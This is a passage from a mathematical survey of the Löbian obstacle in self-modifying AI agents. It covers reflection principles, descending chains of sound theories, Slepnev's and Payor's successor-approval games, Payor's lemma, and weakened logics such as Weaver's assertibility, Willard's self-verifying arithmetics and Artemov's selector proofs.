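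An agent in this line does not try to prove that its actions are safe forever. Let Safe(b, κ) be the sentence "if action b takes place, nothing bad happens during the next κ steps". The agent takes b once it has proved Safe(b, κ) in T_κ. Suppose that it considers building a successor with the same theory and the same rule, and that the building takes one harmless step. It can reason as follows:

1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove, since nothing can go wrong in no steps.
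2. If κ > 0, the successor will take an action c only after checking a proof in T_κ of Safe(c, κ).
3. By the reflection axiom, Safe(c, κ − 1) is true.
4. So nothing bad happens during the one step of building or the κ − 1 steps after it, which makes κ steps in all.

The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument, so the line can continue indefinitely. Because T_κ is sound for every value of κ, an action that is provably safe for κ steps is in fact safe for any number of steps.

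The descent through PA+7, PA+6 and so on is still present, but hidden. Replacing κ with a particular number n gives a theory with exactly the same theorems as PA+n. When n is 0, the new axioms are trivial and only PA remains. When n is 1, they amount to uniform reflection for PA, and when n is 2, to uniform reflection for PA+1, and so on. Each handover therefore uses up one level, but no axiom fixes the number of levels, so no agent ever reaches the last one.

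T_κ cannot prove κ > 0, because its axioms also hold when κ is 0. It also cannot prove any upper limit on κ. It proves the same sentences without κ as PA does, since replacing κ with 0 turns any proof of such a sentence into a proof in PA. The statement that the successor will be safe forever does not contain κ, so the parent cannot prove it, because the case κ = 0 leaves the parent with the original Löbian obstacle.

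The agent can use somewhat more mathematics than PA when it acts. T_κ proves that if κ > 0, then every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. A safety proof can assume κ > 0 because Safe(b, κ) is trivially true when κ = 0, so the agent can rely on Goodstein's theorem. To use a fact that requires PA+2, it would have to assume κ > 1. Such a fact cannot help it show that the next step is safe, because Safe(b, κ) must also hold when κ = 1. In general, an agent can use only the theorems of PA+k to show that the first k steps are safe.

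Goals must also split into conditions on individual steps, so that any failure happens at a particular step. "Press the button by step 100" meets this requirement because missing the deadline is a failure at step 100, but "press the button at some time" doesn't, because no finite wait counts as a failure.

Fallenstein's transfinite variant eases this restriction by letting κ stand for an ordinal. The axiom cannot keep κ − 1, because a limit such as ω has no ordinal just before it, so it allows a step from κ to any smaller ordinal. An agent at ω may then put off pressing the button, but when it hands over it has to choose an ordinary number, and that number sets a deadline. (Weaver's system has a variant that uses constants in a similar way, and Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar later implemented a related idea in HOL, a proof assistant.)

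### A chain of sound theories

An agent whose goal is only that something never happens can do without κ. It needs to know that its successor's theory is consistent. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a construction worked out with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It keeps Herreshoff's condition and weakens what follows it, so that Fₙ is PA together with the single axiom

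ψ(n) → Con(Fₙ₊₁).

The consistency proof, carried out in ZFC, is nearly the same as before. If ZFC is inconsistent, there is a first number k for which ψ fails. Then Fₖ proves the same theorems as PA, Fₖ₋₁ is equivalent to PA + Con(PA), and so on up to F₀. ZFC proves all these theories consistent, and the rest of the argument is the same as for H₀.

This time the theories are also sound, because the only axiom that Fₙ adds to PA is true. The axiom states that if ψ(n) holds, then Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, and Fₙ₊₁ is in fact consistent.

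If a consistent extension of PA proves that every number passes some finite check, then every number does pass it. PA can prove this, and Fₙ proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Fₙ can prove that any statement of this form is true if Fₙ₊₁ proves it. An agent that uses Fₙ can therefore approve a successor that uses Fₙ₊₁ when the goal has this form. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", assuming that a bounded calculation can settle whether the world still exists at a given time.

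Each theory in this chain still proves slightly less than the one before, since Fₙ proves Con(Fₙ₊₁) and Fₙ₊₁ does not. A coarser measure of strength is a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal, which measures roughly how long an induction the theory can justify. This ordinal can never rise along the chain, because Fₙ proves everything that Fₙ₊₁ does, and it cannot fall infinitely often, so from some point on it stays the same. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the chain has the same ordinal as PA.

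For any particular n, PA can prove that Fₙ proves Con(Fₙ₊₁), but it cannot prove this for all n at once. Suppose it could, and let τ be the sentence "every Fₙ is inconsistent". If PA proved τ, each Fₙ would prove that Fₙ₊₁ is both consistent and inconsistent, so τ would be true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA would prove □τ → τ and, by Löb's theorem, τ itself. That is impossible, because τ is false and PA is sound. An agent in the chain can therefore check as many of the coming handovers as it likes, one by one, but it cannot prove that every later agent will find its own handover acceptable.

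### Which chains exist

Haim Gaifman asked whether a computer can list an infinite sequence of consistent theories, each of which proves the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found that it can. Later researchers asked what happens when each theory proves more about the next than its consistency. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) settled the main cases in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*.

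They grade soundness by the complexity of sentences. A Σ₂ sentence has the form "there is an x such that for every y …", followed by a condition that a finite computation can check. A theory is Σ₂-sound if it proves no false Σ₂ sentence. The table covers theories with checkable axioms that contain enough arithmetic.

| What each theory proves about the next | Condition on the theories | Can a computer list such a chain? |
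|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | Sound | Yes: Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay; Fallenstein |
| It is consistent, and PA proves this of all links at once | Consistent | No: Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay |
| It is Σ₁-sound | Σ₁-sound | Yes: Pakhomov and Walsh |
| It is Σ₂-sound | Σ₂-sound | No: Pakhomov and Walsh |
| Uniform reflection for all formulas of arithmetic | Consistent | Yes: Visser; Herreshoff |

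The last two rows are compatible because Visser's and Herreshoff's theories are not Σ₂-sound, or even Σ₁-sound. The rows also show that no better choice of ψ could repair Herreshoff's chain. A theory that proves uniform reflection for the next also proves that the next is Σ₂-sound. If every theory in a chain does this and a computer can list the chain, the theories cannot all be Σ₂-sound.

The impossibility proof for Σ₂-soundness is short. It uses the fact that a Σ₂-sound theory is consistent with every true Π₂ sentence, since otherwise it would refute one, and the negation of a Π₂ sentence is Σ₂. Let DS be the sentence "some program lists theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … such that T₀ is Σ₂-sound and each theory proves that the next is Σ₂-sound". Take a weak theory of arithmetic that all the theories contain, add DS as an axiom, and reason in the result:

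1. Drop T₀ from the list. It is still true that each remaining theory proves the next one Σ₂-sound. This is a Π₂ sentence, because it states that for every link there is a proof.
2. T₀ is Σ₂-sound, so it is consistent with this sentence.
3. T₀ also proves that T₁ is Σ₂-sound. Together with the sentence from line 1, this gives DS again, for the list that starts at T₁.
4. T₀ is therefore consistent with DS, and so is the weak theory that it contains.

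The weak theory with DS has thus proved its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent, so DS is false.

The proof breaks down for Σ₁-soundness at line 2. A Σ₁-sound theory is consistent with every true Π₁ sentence, but the sentence about the links is Π₂. Pakhomov and Walsh build an unending chain, which shows that the result itself fails for Σ₁-soundness. An axiom of their nth theory states that some number p codes a proof of a false Σ₁ sentence in IΣ₂, the fragment of PA with induction only for Σ₂ formulas. It also states that one can iterate reflection for Σ₁ sentences p − n times over a weak base theory. No standard number codes such a proof, so p is nonstandard in any model of the theory, and repeatedly subtracting 1 from it never reaches 0. The next theory needs one level of reflection fewer, which is why its predecessor can prove it Σ₁-sound. The axioms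 are false, but Pakhomov and Walsh prove that they imply no false Σ₁ sentence.

Agents with these theories cannot procrastinate forever. If every agent waited, the first would have proved that some agent will press the button, although none ever does. This theorem would be a false Σ₁ sentence, because a finite computation can check whether an agent presses within a time limit.

The boundary between Σ₁ and Σ₂ affects which goals successive agents can keep trusting each other's proofs about. A theory is Σ₁-sound exactly when it is Π₂-sound, so one agent after another can rely on proofs of Π₂ goals such as "every request will eventually get an answer". The goal "from some time on, the machine stays in a safe state" is Σ₂. If every theory in the line is Σ₂-sound and a computer can list the theories, the agents cannot pass on trust in proofs of such goals indefinitely.

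Montalbán and Shavrukov independently asked whether a chain could avoid the impossibility result by being too complicated for a computer to list. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how the chain is described. If the description states which sentences are axioms of the nth theory, then a Π₁ formula can describe a chain of Σ₂-sound theories, but no Σ₁ formula can. If the description instead gives a program that lists the nth theory's axioms, then a Π₂ formula can describe such a chain, but no Σ₂ formula can. These chains are of little use to agents, because a line of successors that starts from one program and develops by computation, without outside input, lists its theories as it goes, so the original theorem applies to it.

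Pakhomov and Walsh prove that there is no infinite chain of theories, computable or not, in which each theory proves only true Π¹₁ sentences and proves that the next theory does too. A Π¹₁ sentence says that every set of numbers has a certain arithmetical property. An example is the claim that a particular ordering of the numbers has no infinite descending sequence. The theories in the proof speak of sets of numbers as well as numbers, and they extend ACA₀, a version of ACA with less induction and the same theorems about numbers as PA. *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) extends the result to many theories whose axioms no computer can list.

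An agent that insists on being able to prove its successor right about all Π¹₁ sentences must give up mathematical strength at each handover, just as a telomere shortens with each cell division. Every theory has an ordinal rank, and under this requirement the successor's rank is always lower. Pakhomov and Walsh show that, for theories somewhat stronger than ACA₀, this rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength.

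### Slepnev's game

In all these chains, the parent proves something about the soundness of its successor's theory. Another approach keeps the theory fixed and changes what the parent must prove about the successor. In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, Vladimir Slepnev proposed a small game for testing such proof requirements.

In this game, a program X answers one of two questions: "Would you like some chocolate?" or "Do you accept this program Y as your successor?" X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. So that computing time is not a constraint, X may ask an oracle whether PA proves a given sentence.

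A program that takes the chocolate and rejects every successor wins, but it can never improve. One that accepts only exact copies of itself also wins, but it rejects a copy that differs by a single character. A third program accepts a successor when PA proves that the successor wins. PA is sound, so this program also wins, but the Löbian obstacle makes it reject itself.

If the rule is relaxed so that X accepts Y when PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", X trivially accepts itself, but it also accepts every other program. Let B be the sentence "X accepts Y". A winner accepts only winners, so PA proves that B implies "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". If PA proves B, it also proves this conditional, so X accepts Y under the relaxed rule. So PA proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B. The self-referential condition in the *Walkthrough* likewise approves whatever it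 examines.

Slepnev's solution counts how many generations a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. The program X takes the chocolate, and accepts Y when PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts itself, since no program loses in fewer steps than itself. It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

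X wins because it cannot lose in any finite number of steps. It cannot lose in one step, because it takes the chocolate. PA is sound, so no successor that X accepts can lose in one step either, and X therefore cannot lose in two. Its successors then cannot lose in two steps, so X cannot lose in three, and so on.

Löb's theorem causes no problem here because accepting Y no longer makes the condition for accepting it true. If X accepts Y and X cannot lose in n + 1 steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose in n steps. The rule requires that Y cannot lose in n + 1 steps, so a proof in PA must establish the extra step from facts about Y.

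A reader suggested another rule, under which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts. Slepnev found a program that his own rule accepts but the reader's rule rejects, so a rule of this kind can be safe without being the most permissive.

### Promising a proof later

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result*, published in May 2025, uses the same game. It begins with the third program again, a bot that takes the chocolate and accepts Y when T proves that Y is good, where "good" means that every finite chain of accepted successors starting from Y takes the chocolate. If T proved this bot good, it would prove □good(Y) → good(Y) for every program Y, even one that refuses chocolate. By Löb's theorem, no consistent T does that.

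On Payor's diagnosis, the bot is looking now for one proof of fixed length that vouches for all later proofs, however long they are. It would be enough to prove that whenever a successor comes up for approval, a proof of that successor's safety will exist at that time. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula good* that says this:

good*(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and for every Y, if X accepts Y, then □good*(Y).

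The new bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □good*(Y). It meets the first requirement for being good* by construction. The second requirement is that for every Y, if □good*(Y), then □good*(Y), which is a tautology. T therefore proves that the bot is good*, so the bot accepts itself. Every generation uses the same theory, and nobody has to prove reflection for it.

The definition uses "and" where the condition that approved every action, ψ(b) ↔ (Safe(b) ∨ □ψ(b)), used "or", so it avoids that problem even though it may look just as circular. The "or" let a proof of ψ(b) stand in for actual safety, but under this definition a bot that refuses the chocolate is never good*, whatever T proves about its successors. T also proves that any two solutions of the formula are equivalent, which answers one reader's worry that bots built from different solutions would distrust each other.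 If T proved two solutions equivalent, the parts of their definitions inside the box would match, and so the solutions would be equivalent. T can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves the equivalence.

The new bot accepts the old bot and every successor that the old bot accepts, but it rejects some programs that look harmless. One example is a bot that accepts Y when □□good*(Y), which means it looks for a proof that a proof of good*(Y) exists. Approving this bot would require T to prove □□good*(Y) → □good*(Y) for every Y. When Y refuses chocolate, this amounts to □□⊥ → □⊥, which no Σ₁-sound theory proves about itself.

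The bot proves less about its line of successors than the agent in the last section had to prove. T proves that the bot will have a proof for its successor, which will have a proof for the next, and so on. It does not prove that the later successors will take the chocolate. That conclusion requires assuming that T is sound, which only a person outside the system can do. If T is sound, every chain takes the chocolate.

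The method is also easier to apply here because the game has separate questions about chocolate and successors, so the programmer can attach the extra box to only one of them. This separates acting on the world from changing oneself, a boundary the *Walkthrough* found hard to maintain for a real agent. Payor calls the method brittle for a related reason: the added box works only because another proof search comes right after it. Payor also notes that a commenter named Giles had suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

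### Payor's lemma

Payor is also the source of a lemma that sometimes does the work of Löb's theorem:

If T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". The sentence □x → x then states that the group is trustworthy, meaning that it cooperates if it verifies that it will. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy in this sense.

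The proof takes five lines:

1. T ⊢ x → (□x → x), by propositional logic.
2. T ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. T ⊢ □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. T ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 3 by D1.
5. T ⊢ x, from line 4 and the assumption.

Löb's proof also needed D3 and a special sentence S from the diagonal lemma. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the proof of Payor's lemma uses only D1 and D2, so Payor's lemma holds in every normal modal logic, that is, for any notion of "box" that obeys those two rules.

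The lemma can replace Löb's theorem in designing programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code. In a Löbian design, each program cooperates if it finds a proof of x. T then proves □x → x, so x follows by Löb's theorem. In a design based on the lemma, each program cooperates if it finds a proof of □x → x. T then proves □(□x → x) → x, so x follows by the lemma.

But the lemma is weaker than Löb's theorem, because its assumption is stronger. Line 3 derives □x → x, from which Löb's theorem would yield x. However, knowing that T proves □x → x is not enough to apply the lemma, which also requires showing that □(□x → x) implies x. The lemma therefore does not yield the second incompleteness theorem. When x is ⊥, the lemma states only that if T proves that T does not prove its own consistency, then T is inconsistent.

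The lemma also does not remove the Löbian obstacle, because Löb's theorem still holds for provability in T. It has an advantage for notions of belief for which Löb's theorem fails. If the box means "someone knows that", for example, then □x → x holds for every x. Löb's theorem would then make every sentence provable, but the lemma would not. The online reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes it as a proposed alternative whose main attraction is that it may extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

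Payor's successor bot approves itself by a tautology, without relying on the lemma. Löb's theorem is used only to compare different definitions of a good successor.

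## Can a system vouch for itself if truth, provability or the logic is weakened?

Payor's bot reasons in an ordinary theory but uses a different test for successors. Other proposals weaken the theory or its statements about itself. Each gives up an assumption of one of the theorems that block self-trust. Tarski's theorem requires a predicate that satisfies both directions of Tr(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ. Löb's theorem requires a theory that can code its own sentences and a notion of provability that obeys D1, D2 and D3.

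### Assertibility in place of truth

Weaver's solution in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* replaces truth with assertibility. A sentence is assertible when it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics this means a proof in the informal sense, an argument that really does justify its conclusion, whatever formal system it belongs to. Write As(φ) for "φ is assertible". The predicate applies to all sentences, including those that contain As, and it has these axioms:

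- As(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ As(φ) ∧ As(ψ), and As(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ As(φ) ∨ As(ψ).
- As(∀n φ(n)) ↔ ∀n As(φ(n)), and ∃n As(φ(n)) → As(∃n φ(n)).
- As(φ → ψ) → (As(φ) → As(ψ)).
- φ → As(φ), which Weaver calls capture.

Capture is one half of Tarski's biconditional. Weaver leaves out the other half, As(φ) → φ, which he calls release. In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) points out that taking release as an axiom is circular, even though it looks obvious because a perfect justification cannot lead to a falsehood. Once release is an axiom, people use it in proofs and then rely on it to justify those same proofs.

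The logic is intuitionistic, so the law of excluded middle ("φ or not φ") does not hold in general. Weaver keeps the law for sentences of arithmetic and drops it for sentences that contain As. The axiom for "or" then implies that for every arithmetical φ, either φ or ¬φ is assertible. Within arithmetic, assertibility therefore behaves more like truth than like provability, because no consistent theory that has checkable axioms and includes basic arithmetic can prove or refute every arithmetical sentence.

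The liar sentence is now harmless. Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬As(L). If L holds, then ¬As(L) follows from the equivalence and As(L) follows from capture, which is a contradiction. So ¬L is a theorem. ¬L is equivalent to ¬¬As(L), but intuitionistic logic does not let us cancel the two negations, so this argument does not yield As(L).

Adding either release or excluded middle would bring the paradox back. With release, As(L) implies L, so from ¬L we get ¬As(L), which is L, a contradiction. Excluded middle would prove As(⊥), because it follows whether or not As(L) holds. If As(L) holds, then L and ¬L are both assertible, and so is ⊥. If ¬As(L) holds, then L holds, which contradicts ¬L, so anything follows, including As(⊥).

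The theory still proves ¬¬As(L) for the liar sentence L. It also proves that As(L) implies As(⊥), so it proves ¬¬As(⊥). Weaver reads this as an admission that we cannot rule out that an absurdity is assertible. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove ¬As(⊥), which would be the natural way to declare one's own standards of justification safe.

### Every theorem is assertible

Let S be a theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA. Weaver adds the axioms for As, induction for formulas that contain As, and one more axiom, which states that all the other axioms are assertible. Call the result S⁺. It proves that every theorem of S⁺ is assertible:

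1. The extra axiom makes all the other axioms assertible, and capture makes the extra axiom itself assertible.
2. If φ and φ → ψ are assertible, then so is ψ, by the axiom for "if".
3. By induction along any proof in S⁺, every line is assertible, including the last.

CT proves the soundness of PA in the same way, but S⁺, unlike CT, also covers its own theorems.

S⁺ also proves As(Con(S⁺)). Like PA, S⁺ proves that for every x it is provable that x does not code a proof of ⊥. Each such instance is therefore assertible, and the axiom for "for all" combines them into one assertible general sentence. Löb's theorem still holds for provability in S⁺, but it restricts □φ → φ, whereas S⁺ proves □φ → As(φ) and, without release, has no rule for inferring φ from As(φ).

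All the axioms for As hold if As applies to every sentence, and in that case the theorem is empty. Weaver therefore needs a second result, that if S is sound and φ is a false arithmetical sentence, then S⁺ proves none of φ, As(φ), As(As(φ)) or any further iteration.

The proof defines in stages which sentences count as false. At stage 0, false equations count as false and no sentence of the form As(φ) does. At each later stage, As(φ) counts as false if φ did at the stage before. An implication counts as false at a given stage if, at that stage or an earlier one, its conclusion was false and its premise was not. The other connectives behave as usual, and a sentence that becomes false stays false. Weaver checks that no axiom ever becomes false and that modus ponens (inferring ψ from φ and φ → ψ) never derives a false sentence from premises that are not false. So no theorem is ever false. A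 false arithmetical φ is false at stage 0, As(φ) at stage 1, and so on, which means that none of these sentences is a theorem.

The liar sentence L, which states that As(L) implies ⊥, shows why the logic has to change. L is false at stage 0 because As(L) is not yet false. At stage 1, As(L) becomes false. From then on, As(L) and its negation both count as false, so "As(L) or not As(L)" does as well.

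This argument is made outside S⁺ and assumes that S is sound. Consistency is not enough, because if S is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", then S⁺ proves □⊥ and therefore As(⊥).

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's licensing rule lets his agent take any action given As(φ) that it could take given φ. The rule deals with each single-agent trust problem.

- If the agent learns that φ is provable, from an assistant or from its own reasoning, it can infer As(φ) and act.
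- If it proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … are all provable, then each is assertible, so ∀n φ(n) is assertible.
- If it proves φ ∨ □φ, then As(φ) follows in both cases, by capture in the first and from provability in the second.

The rule also avoids the danger of deleting the boxes in □Con(PA) → □⊥, which would leave the false sentence Con(PA) → ⊥. In S⁺, provability implies assertibility but not the reverse, and no axiom derives As(φ → ψ) from As(φ) → As(ψ), so the rule does not license that sentence.

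Delegating action is harder for this reason. Suppose the parent must prove "if I take this action, then G", where G is the goal, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. Whatever the successor proves is assertible, so the parent can prove "if I build the successor, then As(G)". But the licensing rule requires the whole implication "if I build the successor, then G" to be assertible, and that does not follow from the parent's result.

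Each handover therefore adds one As. Weaver could let the first agent act on a proof that its action leads to G with seven As's in front, its successor on six, and so on, but that line ends like the one that starts from PA+7. He instead adds infinitely many constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, with the axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for each i. The ith agent acts only if it can prove that the action leads to G with κᵢ As's in front. The first agent knows that the second will act only on a proof with κ₂ of them. Since that proof's conclusion is assertible, the first agent gets one more, which makes κ₁, and it can approve. (It must also prove that the second agent will act at all.)

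Any finite set of these axioms is true of some ordinary numbers, so the axioms introduce no contradiction. But no ordinary number can go down by 1 forever, so only nonstandard numbers satisfy them all. Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism also uses an unspecified number, but its axioms are true of every ordinary number. Weaver calls his solution nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as usually posed, has a standard one. He assumes without proof that his two theorems carry over to the system with constants. The derivation uses no facts about G, so it seems to allow a line of agents that each build the next and never press the button. Weaver's more cautious alternative lets the second agent prove theorems but forbids it to act.

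### Truth without excluded middle

One could try to keep a real truth predicate by changing only the logic. Weaver describes a small system with predicates for assertibility, truth and meaningfulness that apply to all its sentences. If φ is meaningful, then "φ if and only if φ is true" is assertible. For the ordinary liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", the system proves that ⊥ is assertible if the sentence is meaningful, and that the sentence is not not meaningful. The system has to leave open whether the sentence is meaningful. Weaver proves the system consistent, but it has no numbers or quantifiers, so it cannot describe its own proofs.

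Bryan Ford's reflective grounded arithmetic does contain arithmetic, but it drops excluded middle and changes what "for all" means. Ford's *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (2026) explains that a general statement is true when the system's own proof search certifies it for an unspecified number, false when the search refutes a particular instance, and in some cases neither. Ford's *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (2026) defines a truth predicate for the full language inside the system, with proofs checked in Isabelle/HOL. Whenever the system proves a formula, it also proves that the formula is true.

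That is close to what Tarski's theorem rules out for a classical theory. But according to Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026), the system needs an additional inference rule to derive its consistency as one general sentence, and this rule makes the system strictly stronger. An agent would also have to check that its goals keep their intended meaning under the new reading of "for all", because "the machine is safe at every moment" now means that a proof search succeeds.

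### Arithmetic that cannot prove that products exist

Dan Willard has studied theories that prove their own consistency since the early 1990s. He uses the diagonal lemma to construct an axiom that means "no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the base axioms together with this axiom". Adding such an axiom to PA would make the theory inconsistent, by the second incompleteness theorem, but Willard found weaker base theories that stay consistent when it is added.

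These theories do not prove that any two numbers have a product, because that claim would help them meet a condition of the second incompleteness theorem. The condition, D2, requires the theory to show that two proofs always combine into a third. With an economical coding, putting two proofs end to end gives a text whose code is about as large as the product of the two codes. A theory that cannot prove that products always exist may therefore be unable to show that the combined proof always exists. It can still calculate particular products and state facts about multiplication as a relation between three numbers.

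The theories that keep addition as a total operation also restrict what counts as a proof to tableau proofs, which start from the negation of a sentence and break it into parts until every branch contains a contradiction. Such a proof uses no lemmas. Logicians can remove the lemmas from any ordinary proof, but this can make it enormously longer, and a theory that cannot prove that any two numbers have a product cannot prove that proofs of that length exist. So the theory may prove that no tableau proof proves a contradiction but be unable to prove the same for ordinary proofs.

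There is little room for improvement. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), Willard recalls that two of his tableau systems lose their exemption if their base theory includes the claim that products always exist. The proof format also matters. For another set of axioms, no consistent extension proves its own consistency for tableau proofs, but some do for Herbrand proofs, a similar format in which some proofs are exponentially longer. In *On How the Introducing of a New θ Function Symbol* (2016), Willard looks for systems that can recognise at least fragments of their own consistency for ordinary proofs.

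An agent would lose a good deal of mathematics. It could not prove in general that a program which multiplies its inputs will finish, and ordinary reasoning about software constantly relies on such claims. It would also gain less than it needs. In PA, consistency implies that every provable claim of the form "every number passes this finite check" is true. A self-verifying theory cannot in general prove this implication. As we saw, the diagonal lemma and D1 are enough to show that a consistent theory cannot prove □G → G for its Gödel sentence G. A theory where both hold may therefore prove its own consistency but still be unable to prove that G is true if it is provable. Since G has the form "no number codes a proof of G", the parent still lacks line 3 of its argument even for claims that something never happens.

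### A procedure that checks each proof

Sergei Artemov keeps PA, its logic and its provability predicate, but disputes that the sentence Con(PA) adequately expresses PA's consistency. On his account, the consistency of PA is a list of claims: 0 does not code a proof of ⊥, 1 does not, and so on. These claims concern actual finite derivations, whereas Con(PA) puts them under one quantifier, which in some models of PA also ranges over nonstandard elements that code no derivation. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov therefore calls it a fallacy to infer from the unprovability of Con(PA) that PA cannot prove its own consistency.

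What, then, does it mean to prove an infinite list F₀, F₁, F₂, …? Artemov's answer is a selector proof, which consists of a program s that computes a proof of Fₙ from n, and a proof in PA that s always succeeds:

PA ⊢ ∀x (s(x) codes a proof of Fₓ).

For consistency, the selector works as follows:

1. Given a derivation D, compute a level n of quantifier complexity that covers all its formulas.
2. Take PA's truth predicate Trₙ for that level.
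3. Prove in PA that every line of D is true in the sense of Trₙ.
4. Prove in PA that ⊥ is not true in that sense, so ⊥ is not a line of D.

The selector needs only a suitable truth predicate for each derivation, not a single predicate that works for all of them, which Tarski's theorem rules out. PA can verify that the method for building these predicates always works.

Mathematicians routinely accept such proofs. For example, they accept that PA proves φ → ¬¬φ for every φ because a procedure yields a proof for each φ, even though no single sentence of PA states all these instances. Artemov asks why consistency should have to meet a higher standard.

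Heck raised a serious difficulty and later defended it in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019). PA proves that each number provably codes no proof of ⊥, but the same argument works for any theory that contains a little arithmetic, even an inconsistent one such as PA with the axiom 0 = 1.

Artemov (2019) replied in the same discussion that Heck had analysed a notion that Artemov himself rejected. In his 2024 paper he grants the underlying point and gives a "fake" selector, which tests whether x codes a proof of ⊥. If x does, the selector derives from ⊥ the sentence that x codes no such proof, and if not, it returns the calculation. This selector meets the formal definition for the list of sentences, but Artemov does not count it as a proof of consistency, because the proofs it returns need not show that x is free of contradiction. He holds that a consistency proof must also be a sound informal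 argument, and he notes that those on Gödel's side also rely on informal judgement when they choose Con(PA) over Rosser's provable substitute.

That is fair as a reply to a philosopher. It does not help a machine that has only the formal sentence to reason from. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, measures how much the sentence says. If a finite computation can check F(x), then

∀x □F(x) ↔ (Con(T) → ∀x F(x)),

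where □ is provability in T, and a weak base theory proves this equivalence. When F(x) says that x does not code a proof of ⊥ in T, the right-hand side becomes Con(T) → Con(T). In this sense a theory's selector proof of its own consistency tells it only that it is consistent if it is consistent. The same formula explains a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found independently: PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), because PA does not prove that Con(PA) implies it.

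Other famous unprovable statements also have selector proofs. Gadsby lists Goodstein's theorem among them, so if a selector proof counts as a proof of the general claim, PA proves Goodstein's theorem.

Artemov argues that the result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI, since a formal system can certify its actual derivations. This is right for derivations that someone has already produced, and the parent in the Löbian obstacle could certify those too. The parent's difficulty is with proofs that nobody has found yet. In the puzzle of the two registers, the parent can prove that for every m, T proves that m does not code a proof of "3 and 5 are a correct pair", but without reflection it cannot conclude that the successor will never find such a proof. A parent could use a selector proof only if its approval rule required less. Payor's rule, for example, requires only a guarantee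 that a proof will exist when the time comes.

Artemov's approach lets a person who already trusts PA regard it as consistent without adding a new axiom, then another for the larger theory that results, and so on. Artemov acknowledges that the value of the proof depends on how much one trusts the theory.

### Agents that do not always know what they know

Löb's argument applies to belief and knowledge as well as to proof. If □φ is read as "the agent believes φ", D2 means that the agent draws conclusions from its beliefs, and D3 means that whenever it believes something, it also believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief meet all the conditions for Löb's theorem once agents can consider self-referential sentences. One of them, KD45, also has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction.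 Since this is an axiom, the agent believes it, and by Löb's theorem it then believes a contradiction.

Ahrenbach drops D3, for knowledge and for belief. With K for "the agent knows" and B for "the agent believes", the axioms of his main system are:

- K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ), and the same for B.
- Kφ → φ: what the agent knows is true.
- Bφ → ¬B¬φ: its beliefs are consistent.
- Kφ → Bφ: it believes what it knows.
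- Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ: if it believes φ, it does not also believe that it fails to know φ.

Another rule, the counterpart of D1, lets one infer Kφ from any theorem φ. A weaker variant replaces the last axiom with Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ. To show that Löb's theorem does not follow, Ahrenbach gives a possible-worlds model in which the agent believes whatever holds in all the worlds it considers possible. Löb's theorem for belief fails in one of the model's worlds.

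But the models contain no self-referential sentences, and Ahrenbach insists that a realistic agent must be able to handle them. If we add a sentence N equivalent to ¬KN, "the agent does not know this sentence", the truth axiom gives KN → N, and the argument that showed T cannot prove □G → G then produces a contradiction. This argument does not use D3, so dropping D3 does not prevent the contradiction in the knowledge half of the logic. Richard Montague published a general version of the argument in 1963.

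The axioms for belief alone, without those that mention K, are consistent even with self-reference. The truth predicate of the theory FS satisfies distribution, consistency and the rule for theorems, and FS is consistent.

Such an agent seems able to trust what a copy of itself knows. If the truth axiom holds for all agents, each agent knows that whatever the copy knows is true, so it can infer "I know φ" from "I know that the copy knows φ". But this inference uses the axiom that causes the contradiction, and it does not help the agent tell which of the copy's conclusions are knowledge. No axiom lets the agent infer φ, or even "I believe φ", from "the copy believes φ". The agent has no general assurance about its own beliefs either.

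An agent that acts on proofs cannot do without D3, because D3 holds automatically when believing φ means having a proof of φ in a theory with enough arithmetic. A designer who wants to avoid D3 needs a notion of belief other than proof in such a theory.

| Approach | What it drops | What the system proves about itself | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
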